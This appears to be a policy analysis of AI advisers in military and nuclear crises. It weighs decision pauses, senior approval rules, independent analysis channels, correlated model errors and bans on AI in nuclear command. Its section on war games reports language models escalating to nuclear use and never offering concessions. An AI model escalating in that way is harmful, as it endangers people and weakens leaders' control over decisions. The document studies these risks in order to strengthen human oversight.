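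This evidence doesn't fit the problem very well. Drivers have to understand a road they can see, whereas an officer may have to judge where a computer's information came from. The harm from old position data also differs from the harm of thinking for longer. In Viteznik's example, a naval officer sees a 94% confidence score for an approaching attack craft but has no time to ask whether the radio signal really came from the vessel in the image. A five-second pause is long enough to read one 20-word label, so it wouldn't answer her question, but it might prevent her from pressing the button by reflex.

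The proposal would add little delay, because Viteznik exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells and would let operational commanders waive the rule. Five seconds would make no difference to speed or safety for ministers considering an attack, because a pause at that level is useful only if it is long enough for something to happen during it.

A rule could require ministers to wait 30 minutes between deciding on a first strike and giving the order, unless the country is under attack. In that time a satellite might pass over, an ally might call back, or a minister might raise a doubt that seemed awkward to mention in the meeting. The best argument for making the pause compulsory is that people are least likely to choose one when they feel certain. An AI adviser could make them even less likely to pause by giving everyone in the room the same confident assessment within a minute.

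How people use the pause probably matters more than its length. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which combining AI explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Predicting diabetes is quite different from deciding about war, and the experiment doesn't show that waiting alone would help. But it suggests that ministers should spend the half hour on set questions, such as which single report would change their minds if it were false.

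A second approval also slows a decision, but its benefits are more certain if the second person really checks. If two approvers each catch 60% of serious errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the second merely trusts the first's signature, they still catch only 60%, and the second approval just adds delay. Two five-minute reviews take ten minutes in sequence but about five if both people start at once. Starting together also makes it harder for one to copy the other. Separate teams with their own evidence would protect better than two people reading the same draft.

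The case against required pauses is that they give up the initiative, the ability to make an opponent respond to one's own moves. Extra staff or better software cannot shorten a compulsory 30-minute pause. An opponent who learned of the rule could move its mobile launchers every 25 minutes, so they would never be where the strike was aimed. If the rule applied to every order, ten orders in succession would take an extra five hours. The head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that AI tools in the war with Iran help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk. A long enough pause would remove that advantage. Viteznik concedes that even five seconds would put the United States at a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons engage at machine speed.

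This argument is convincing for moving targets and for forces already under fire, but much weaker for the first use of force in a two-day crisis. Forces can also prepare during the pause. If aircraft need 40 minutes to reach their positions and can still turn back, a 30-minute pause on the order to fire adds no delay.

A required pause makes most sense before an action that nobody can undo, with a waiver for a country under attack. The waiver would need a recorded reason and a named person responsible for it, because commanders who can waive the pause freely may come to do so every time.

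### What Senator Gillibrand's approval rule would cover

An approval rule can add almost no delay or bring a headquarters to a halt, depending on what it covers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from approving a "high-consequence" AI application for operational deployment until an official had found in writing that it met a list of requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, operator training, fallback procedures and logs. The official would have to be at least an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

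The most natural reading is that the official approves each application once, before anyone uses it in an operation. That approval would slow deployment but not a decision in a crisis. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, supports this reading because it describes written approval before operational deployment.

Other readings would cost more. The bill defines a high-consequence application as "any use" that the defense secretary designates as especially risky, and operational deployment as use in support of a military mission. A cautious lawyer might conclude that each new mission needs a new approval. MeriTalk describes the proposal more loosely still, as senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. With invented workloads, the cost to senior officials would vary enormously:

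| What needs approval | Number | Senior officials' time |
|---|---|---|
| Each application, once | 20 a year, 4 hours each | 80 hours a year, before use |
| Each new mission | 3 in a week-long crisis, 2 hours each | 6 hours during the crisis |
| Each action | 30 a day, 20 minutes each | 10 hours a day |
| Each output | 100 an hour, 3 minutes each | 5 hours of work every hour |

It is also unclear whether the rule would cover an AI adviser that drafts options for ministers. The bill's compulsory categories include AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. Decision support in "time-sensitive operations" is in the definition but not on the compulsory list, so the defense secretary would probably have to add it.

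The bill's emergency exception applies only to the requirement to notify Congress. The Pentagon would normally have to give notice 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards. If a crisis created a new use that nobody had approved, staff would still have to reach one of a small number of senior officials, who could not delegate the approval to a duty officer.

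A separate part of the bill would apply during a crisis. It would require each application to have an identified person, or chain of people, with the authority and practical ability to pause or override it. It would also require procedures for referring strange outputs to someone else for review. Review would take time only when an output looked wrong, and a time limit would limit the delay.

The proposal hasn't made much progress. No other lawmakers had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Her office's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026) doesn't list senior approval among her provisions in the Senate defence bill. If Congress returns to the idea, it could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that one approval covers an application until its purpose or model changes substantially,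 and by naming deputies who can approve an urgent new use.

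## Independent analysis channels

In an independent analysis channel, a person or machine assesses the same crisis without seeing the AI adviser's answer. An officer who signs off the adviser's draft, by contrast, can be swayed by reading it. The added delay depends mainly on whether the two channels work at the same time. The independent channel offers more protection when the two make different mistakes.

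### Forms of second channel

The most familiar independent channel is a human team that receives the raw reports but not the AI's output. In the border crisis, two analysts would read the same six intelligence reports as the AI adviser and write their own assessment. They might notice something the adviser misread, though a forged report could fool them as easily as it fooled the adviser.

A government can also put the question to a second language model from a different company. This takes about a minute and needs no extra analysts, so it requires less time and staff than other forms of independent analysis.

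A standing critic is a person or small office assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment. Critics have to read the assessment first, so they are less independent than a separate team, but they can go straight to its weakest assumption instead of repeating all the work.

A second type of sensor, such as radar alongside a heat-detecting satellite, collects new evidence, while the other three forms mostly reinterpret evidence the government already has.

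### How the arrangement sets the delay

If the second channel starts only when the first has finished, their times add up. If they start together, the total is

max(*a*, *b*) + *r*

where *a* and *b* are the times the two channels take and *r* is any time spent reconciling their answers.

Suppose the AI adviser answers in one minute, the analysts answer in ten, and leaders meet at minute 15. If the answers agree, consulting the analysts causes no delay. If they conflict and staff need eight minutes to find out why, staff finish at minute 18. The leaders can wait three minutes or start the meeting with the disagreement unresolved. If the answers conflict in one crisis out of five, waiting adds an average of 36 seconds per crisis and three minutes at worst.

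The analysts could instead start after reading the AI's answer. They would finish at minute 11, still well before the meeting, but they would no longer be independent. The two arrangements take almost the same time. Running the channels in parallel saves more time when both are slow. For example, two human teams that each need 20 minutes take 40 minutes in sequence but only 20 in parallel.

Leaders who see the AI's assessment at minute one may become attached to it before the analysts report at minute ten, which can undermine the analysts' assessment. Staff could hold the AI's answer until the analysts finish. This causes no delay if the meeting is at minute 15. If the crisis became urgent at minute five, staff could release the AI's answer then, with a note that the human assessment was unfinished.

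Working in parallel requires more people. If a headquarters has no spare analysts, it will have to take the second team from other work, and the decision will be late if it depends on that work being finished on time. If missiles were coming from a nearby submarine, a ten-minute assessment, even by a spare team, could use up all the time the president had to decide.

### What independence buys

Suppose two channels answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack has begun, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 1% of the time (10% of 10%).

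If the channels tend to go wrong on the same questions, the figure is higher. For two channels with the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both channels are wrong if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance, which is the extra chance due to correlation between the errors. An error with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and multiplying that by the correlation gives the covariance. If each channel has an error rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the terms are 1% and 4.5%, so both channels are wrong 5.5% of the time.

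| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Channels disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | Never | 10% |

Channels that share errors also take less time, because they disagree less often. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to sort out, independent channels add 1.8 minutes on average and the correlated pair adds 0.9. A government that chose its second channel to minimize delay would get one that repeated the first channel's mistakes.

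### Errors that language models share

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation, the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent models.

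A weaker model can be a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. The small models were wrong 34% of the time, however. Putting these figures into the formula for joint errors, adjusted for unequal error rates, shows what a government would gain and lose:

| Second channel for a leading model | Both wrong | Channels disagree |
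|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A small open-weight model | 3.6% | 35% |

To be useful, a second channel has to be accurate as well as different from the first. The small model reduces joint errors slightly, but staff would have to deal with more than five times as many disagreements, and the small model would be wrong in nearly nine out of ten of them.

Judging pairs of answers is very different from assessing a blockade, but models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models may therefore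 be less useful as checks on one another.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so correct answers were often outvoted. Staff who use several models should therefore read the dissenting answers instead of counting votes.

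Asking one model the same question repeatedly is weaker still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, 30 from a single model would be worth about 1.1.

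With more than two models, even accurate correlations between each pair can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, but the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations was 2.3%. The models seem to fail together on some problems for a common reason that pairwise comparisons don't reveal. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

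*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the test closest to intelligence work. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, many of them about geopolitics. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an outcome that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. If two forecasters both gave 50% for every toss of a coin, their errors would match perfectly even though neither had made a mistake. The models were also older and forecast from a short background description.

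Spiro's results offer some support for using people as the second channel. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a combined Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Unlike the models, the users could follow the news while a question was open, but a human intelligence team may have a similar advantage if it can telephone an embassy.

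People may share some of the models' biases even if they have never seen the models' answers. Before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of events in the same subject categories as the models did, probably because the models had learned from human writing. That pattern rests on only five categories and could be chance. The possibility of shared bias is a reason to choose analysts who know the country in question and have their own sources.

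### Three models in the same nuclear crises

Models can share blind spots and still give very different advice. Payne (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

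| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation included accidents that sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of these accidents, and never chose it. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

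The choice of model could change the course of a crisis. In a scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic strike within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as raising alert levels. A government that consulted only one of these models could not tell how much the advice it received depended on which model it had chosen.

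None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position. Ministers who consulted all three would have received conflicting advice on how far to escalate, but no recommendation to concede anything. A human team or a critic could raise the option of a concession in a minute or two.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. If an AI adviser behaved the same way, telling it that time was short could make its advice more aggressive. Staff could ask the question twice, with and without the deadline, and see whether the recommendation changed. The second answer would be ready within a minute or so.

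These results fall far short of proving how the models would behave as advisers. Each percentage in the table is based on only 14 turns as leader, counting both sides when a model played itself. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The models were also playing to win against an opponent, whereas an adviser sets out options for someone else.

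In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. His simulations use more detailed crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and give the model military doctrine and historical cases to work from. He reports that nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited, and that stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining were the most common results. He reached similar conclusions from exercises with people. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the material he gave them.

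### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

Missile warning is the hardest case for a second channel because so little time is available, yet the United States has long used one. Its practice, called dual phenomenology, is to confirm an attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile and its warheads. Sunlight on a cloud might set off a false alarm in a heat sensor but wouldn't produce a radar echo.

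Radar confirmation comes later than the satellite warning because the Earth is curved. A ground radar 3,400 km from a missile can't detect it until it is about 1,000 km up, and an intercontinental missile takes several minutes to climb that far. Suppose the satellites report a launch from Russia at minute one and the radars can confirm it at minute ten. Sending and carrying out a launch order takes about four minutes, so the president would have to decide by minute 26 of a 30-minute flight. Waiting for the radars would still leave 16 minutes to decide, and the president's advisers could join the call during the wait.

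A missile from a nearby submarine might take only 15 minutes to arrive, so the president would have to decide by minute 11. If the radars confirmed the attack at minute five, the president would have six minutes left to decide. There is therefore time to check a second sensor in both cases, but in the submarine case there is almost no time for discussion if the sensors disagree.

Four false alarms show how second sources have worked in practice.

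| Date | False sign of attack | Time before missiles would have landed | What corrected it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on live US warning screens | 15 to 30 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack | About six minutes; fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip produced false missile counts | About 15 minutes for the first missiles shown | The sensors themselves reported no launches | Some minutes; US bomber crews started their engines |
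| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite reported five US missiles | About 30 minutes | An officer's judgment, then the absence of any radar confirmation | No launch preparations known; about 23 minutes before the officer was certain |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine missile to Russian radar | Perhaps 10 to 15 minutes | Further tracking showed it heading away from Russia | Several minutes; the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin |

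In both American cases the sensors were working, but mistakes arose in the computers and communications equipment that carried their data to commanders. If officers had looked only at their screens, a second type of sensor would have made no difference, because its data would have come through the same faulty equipment. The officers discovered the mistakes by checking with the sensor sites directly.

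Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could speed up early-warning assessments by combining infrared and radar data with records of earlier launches. He expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system. Even if he is right about how often the AI would err, one fault could affect both sensors' reports at once, as in 1979, if commanders saw only the AI's combined answer. A direct line to each sensor site would preserve the second channel, and a call need take only a minute or two while the AI works.

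In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, told his superiors that a missile alarm was false before radar could check it, because the supposed missiles were still below the horizon. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm, but Petrov later said he couldn't be sure at the time that it was false. A rule that required radar confirmation would have given him a better basis for the same decision.

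In 1995, Russia spent several minutes tracking a rocket to learn what it was. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A list of expected launches beside the operator would have taken seconds to check and made the tracking unnecessary. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to a dangerous decision that day.

### Critics and competing teams

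The best evidence on appointed critics comes from experiments with business decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used a devil's advocate or debated two opposing plans. The groups that argued produced better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. In a 1989 follow-up study, groups became faster as they gained experience with these methods. A government that wants a critic in a crisis should therefore use one in exercises first.

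An appointed critic may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people came up with more original ideas when they faced a sincere dissenter than someone playing the role. Colleagues can dismiss a critic who objects to everything as just doing the job. If an analyst already doubts the AI's assessment, it makes more sense to give that analyst five minutes with the ministers than to appoint someone else as critic.

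A critic inside government can have little effect, as happened in Israel. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small office to argue against prevailing assessments. The Israeli press reported that the head of this office warned about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023. The warnings took almost no time, but nobody with authority acted on them. Requiring a short written reply to each warning would add perhaps ten minutes and make warnings harder to ignore.

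Competing teams can also replace one bias with another. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet forces and intentions using the same intelligence as its own analysts. The panel, which had a reputation for hawkish views, concluded that the agency had underestimated the Soviet threat. Several of the panel's estimates later proved much too high. The exercise usefully challenged the agency's assumptions, but the members' views made the result fairly predictable. It also took months, so this approach is better suited to preparing long-term assessments before a crisis than to checking them during one.

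### When the channels disagree

A second channel can delay a decision when the evidence conflicts, but that conflict is what leaders most need to know about. They can still act immediately if waiting is too dangerous, just as they can when a provenance label shows that a source is weak.

How much a disagreement should change decision-makers' minds depends on the situation. In an invented example, a missile sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. A second sensor is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

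| What the sensors report | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100,000 beforehand | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
| Both report an attack | 91% | 99.99% |
| First reports an attack, second sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

On a quiet day, a second sensor that detects nothing nearly rules out an attack. In a severe crisis, the same result lowers the probability of an attack from 91% to 9%, which is still frightening, so leaders would be wrong to treat every disagreement between the sensors as a false alarm. An attacker might also jam or destroy one of the sensors, in which case the lack of a detection would be much less reassuring than the table's figures imply. The sensor site should therefore report both what it detects and whether its equipment is working.

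Leaders have more time than that in most disagreements about AI advice. In a crisis that lasts two days, a 20-minute discussion of why the analysts and the adviser disagree takes 0.7% of the time available. Slower responses can also help to calm a nuclear crisis, partly because they leave room for diplomacy, according to a panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting.

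Commanders under pressure may drop the second channel. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, two sources told the Washington Post that Israel had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but abandoned this rule at the start of the war in Gaza. If so, Israel dropped the check just as the number of strikes rose and each mistake became more likely to kill someone.

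A three-minute limit on the discussion would cap the delay. Staff would then give leaders both the adviser's and the analysts' answers, with one sentence on why they differ: "The adviser expects an attack because of the missile fuelling, but the analysts think it is part of an exercise announced last month." Leaders could meanwhile order steps they can reverse, such as moving aircraft to safer bases, and hold back those they can't. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because an adversary that sees bombers starting their engines doesn't know that the Americans are still checking whether a faulty chip caused the warning.

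## Bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions may mean any of three rules. An authority ban forbids AI to order a launch or carry one out. An advice ban forbids it to recommend one. An NC3 ban keeps AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which are the warning sensors, communication links, people and procedures behind nuclear decisions. The authority ban adds no time to the current US decision process. The NC3 ban could delay decisions by minutes during a nuclear warning and by hours in a slower crisis.

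### From detection to order

The table follows an American response to a missile warning, using the published times for each step where they exist.

| Step | Time now | Authority ban | Advice ban | NC3 ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | Perhaps a minute | No change | No change | Gives up any faster detection |
| A crew judges whether the alarm is real | 3 minutes | No change | No change | Gives up some of the 3 minutes |
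| The president hears the options and decides | Under 10 minutes | No change | Gives up AI advice, and avoids questions about it | Same as the advice ban |
| Staff check the president's identity and send the order | About 2 minutes | No change | No change | Gives up any faster message handling |
| Crews fire land-based missiles | 2 minutes | No change | No change | No change |

The authority ban doesn't change current practice because people already make these decisions. It slows them only in comparison with a machine that would decide instead. Judging the alarm, sending the order and firing take about seven minutes, so if missiles would land sooner than that, no president could fire before they landed, however quick the decision. A computer that decided instantly might need only the two minutes for firing. If the missiles would land in seven to 17 minutes, the president could fire in time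 but would have less than the full ten minutes to think. The ban is therefore a disadvantage only in attacks that arrive within about 17 minutes, and only if the United States has to fire before the missiles land.

A ban on AI advice adds little delay after a nuclear warning, because planners write the main strike options well in advance. It might save time, because the president's advisers wouldn't have to ask where an AI recommendation came from. The ban would also remove the danger of following a mistaken AI, as many people did in the experiment with simulated warnings. In a two-day crisis, staff would have to draft nuclear options without AI. If each draft took 18 minutes longer, as the Air Force's trial suggests, six drafts would take an extra 108 minutes. That is less than 4% of the crisis, even if staff had no spare time to absorb the delay.

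A ban on AI advice about nuclear weapons is hard to enforce because an AI adviser that never discusses them can still tell ministers that every conventional option will fail. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries that staff outside the nuclear system might use a language model for ordinary analysis, and that its conclusions could then reach nuclear planners without anyone mentioning the model. He wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear course of action. This provenance label would take seconds to read, but it has to be on the assessment before the crisis starts to move quickly because, as he writes, "there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence".

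A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can lose only a little time in a missile warning, because software cannot help a satellite detect a missile before its engine ignites or help a radar detect one that is still below the horizon. If AI cut the crew's time to assess a warning from three minutes to one, the president would have twelve minutes to decide instead of ten, unless people spent the two minutes saved checking the AI's answer.

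A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may cause longer delays in slower crises. Shanahan lists situation monitoring among the functions of nuclear command in US doctrine, and it includes watching foreign forces and possible targets around the world. Suppose analysts need eight hours to go through a day's satellite images and notice that an adversary's mobile launchers have left their base, while AI and a human check need one hour. A ban that covered this work would delay the warning by seven hours, far longer than any of the quicker checks on AI advice would.

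A government could avoid that drawback by banning AI only in systems that formally belong to NC3. But the intelligence network would still use AI and its conclusions would reach the president, so this narrower ban would let in much of the influence that a wider one would keep out. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many others feed into them.

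How much time a ban adds also depends on how it defines AI. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, defines AI as systems trained on large data sets, as opposed to systems that follow rules programmed in advance. Under that definition, a government could keep its older rule-based warning software, so a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would add no time to today's procedure. A broader definition might force the government to remove software that crews already rely on, and the assessment could then take longer than three minutes.

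### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known argument against even an authority ban is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published on the website War on the Rocks in 2019. They feared that the American command system might not act quickly enough because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time between detection and impact, a problem they called attack-time compression. An enemy who believed it could strike before the president gave an order might be tempted to try. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using responses that people had chosen in advance.

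Proponents argue that the proposal moves the human decision earlier. The president would choose the responses before a crisis, with lawyers and generals in the room, instead of in eight minutes in the middle of the night. This argument deserves a serious answer, because an eight-minute phone call leaves little time for human judgment.

The name "Dead Hand" is a little misleading for the system Lowther and McGiffin wanted. It usually refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system that by most accounts was meant to retaliate after nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, and that left the final step to a duty crew. Perimeter therefore didn't have to respond quickly. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that could respond while an attack was still on its way, when a false alarm is still possible.

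Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, publicly rejected the idea that September, although he was one of the department's strongest advocates of AI. In his 2025 essay, he accepts that AI could improve early warning but concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

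The stealthy missiles that Lowther and McGiffin feared also limit what automation can do. If sensors miss a missile, a computer that depends on them won't detect it either. Automation can save time only between detection and launch, and better sensors would help a president as well as a computer.

False alarms are the more serious difficulty. Those in the United States in 1979 and 1980 show how reliable a dead hand would have to be. They don't prove that one would have started a war, because a better system could check with the sensor sites itself, as American officers did.

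Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack too quick for a president to answer, and that an automatic launch system (a "dead hand") would deter half of these attacks. It would prevent one nuclear war every 2,000 years on average. With one serious false alarm a decade, the system would cause more wars than it prevents if it mistook more than one false alarm in 200 for a real attack. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that limit, engineers would have to test the system on about 600 realistic false alarms without a mistake. The four historical false alarms each had a different cause, so the engineers would also have to anticipate causes that have not yet occurred.

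If the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 100, the system could get one false alarm in 20 wrong and still break even, and about 60 trials would be enough. Whether the system is worth having therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks such an attack is, and also on whether the dead hand deters. An adversary has to know about the system to be deterred by it, but an adversary who knows about it may build another, and each machine would then be monitoring the other's movements.

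The other main reply is that if enough submarines will survive, an enemy gains little by striking before the president can act, and the president can wait. Their crews still need to receive an order, so a government worried about a sudden strike on its leaders has a reason to invest in communications that would survive and in a clear line of succession, neither of which requires a machine to decide. But Shanahan warns that AI might one day let a state reliably find submerged submarines and mobile launchers. That would considerably weaken this reply and help the case for a dead hand more than any other development. He also warns that such tracking, combined with automated launch, would give both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis, which would make a dead hand more dangerous to own.

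### Faster decisions under human authority

Military leaders can want faster nuclear decisions without wanting AI to make them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making." In the same testimony, which Shanahan quotes, he promised that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans."

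Cotton's position is compatible with an authority ban but not with a broad NC3 ban. In the quoted words, he doesn't specify which steps AI would speed up. A faster assessment would give the president more time to think, but if AI replaced discussion with one confident recommendation, the president would decide sooner and with less thought. Six months after the testimony, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's promise, unless Cotton meant planning and analysis at the edges of the nuclear system.

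A clearer proposal comes from Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Robert Peters thinks humans should never give a computer the authority to use nuclear weapons, choose targets or settle a military course of action. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI to forecast how an adversary would react. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons, and a model estimates the possible responses:

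| Chinese response | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters invented these figures to show what an answer might look like. The model would need profiles of Chinese leaders, assumptions about their aims and stakes, and the current position of every side's forces. Staff could prepare most of this before a crisis but would have to update the force positions during it. In a war that had already lasted days, they would probably have time for that work, and the forecast might show a commander a risk nobody had mentioned.

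The table's percentages are hard to check. It gives a 12% chance of a nuclear response. Suppose the United States attacks and China doesn't use nuclear weapons. That outcome had an 88% chance if the model was right and a 95% chance if the true risk was only 5%, so observing it would barely help us tell which figure was better. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of days, but there is no record of conventional strikes on Chinese strategic bases to check these against.

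Peters calls the model a single input and concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary better than people can. His conclusion depends on that condition. He cites the King's College London war games as a reason not to give AI the decision. A model that escalates as readily as the models in those games when it plays a leader might also expect too much escalation from real leaders, though a model that plays a leader poorly could still be a decent forecaster.

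His second use of AI would probably break a ban on AI advice. In it, a president orders a nuclear reply to a Chinese nuclear strike and wants the reply to end the war. The commander gives the model several strike options, and it calculates which is most likely to end the war and which carries the highest risk of a full-scale nuclear response. Nobody has asked the model for a recommendation, but an officer who sees that one option is the most likely to end the war will find it hard not to treat that result as a recommendation. A government that wants the forecasts without the recommendation could ask for ranges instead of a ranking and have a separate team make its own estimates first.

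### What governments have promised

Governments' promises so far most closely resemble an authority ban. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is not binding, and its wording doesn't cover advice or warning systems.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise in a 2022 working paper for the UN, which did not mention AI. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, but AI may still contribute as long as people stay in control and involved. According to Shanahan, the US State Department's draft declaration on responsible military AI contained the same promise. The published version doesn't refer to nuclear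 weapons.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that executing a president's decision requires positive human action. The section doesn't forbid any particular system or keep AI out of the analysis that a president receives.

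The widest commitment, though not legally binding, is resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, members demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This wording implies that some of these systems will contain AI, so the resolution does not ban AI from NC3. Members also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

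| Commitment | What people must control | AI advice | AI in NC3 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Political |
| French, British and US formula | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Allowed with human control | Allowed with human control | National policy |
| US act for fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Not forbidden | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Policy stated in law |
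| Resolution 80/23 | All NC3 systems | Allowed with human control | Allowed with human control | Not binding |

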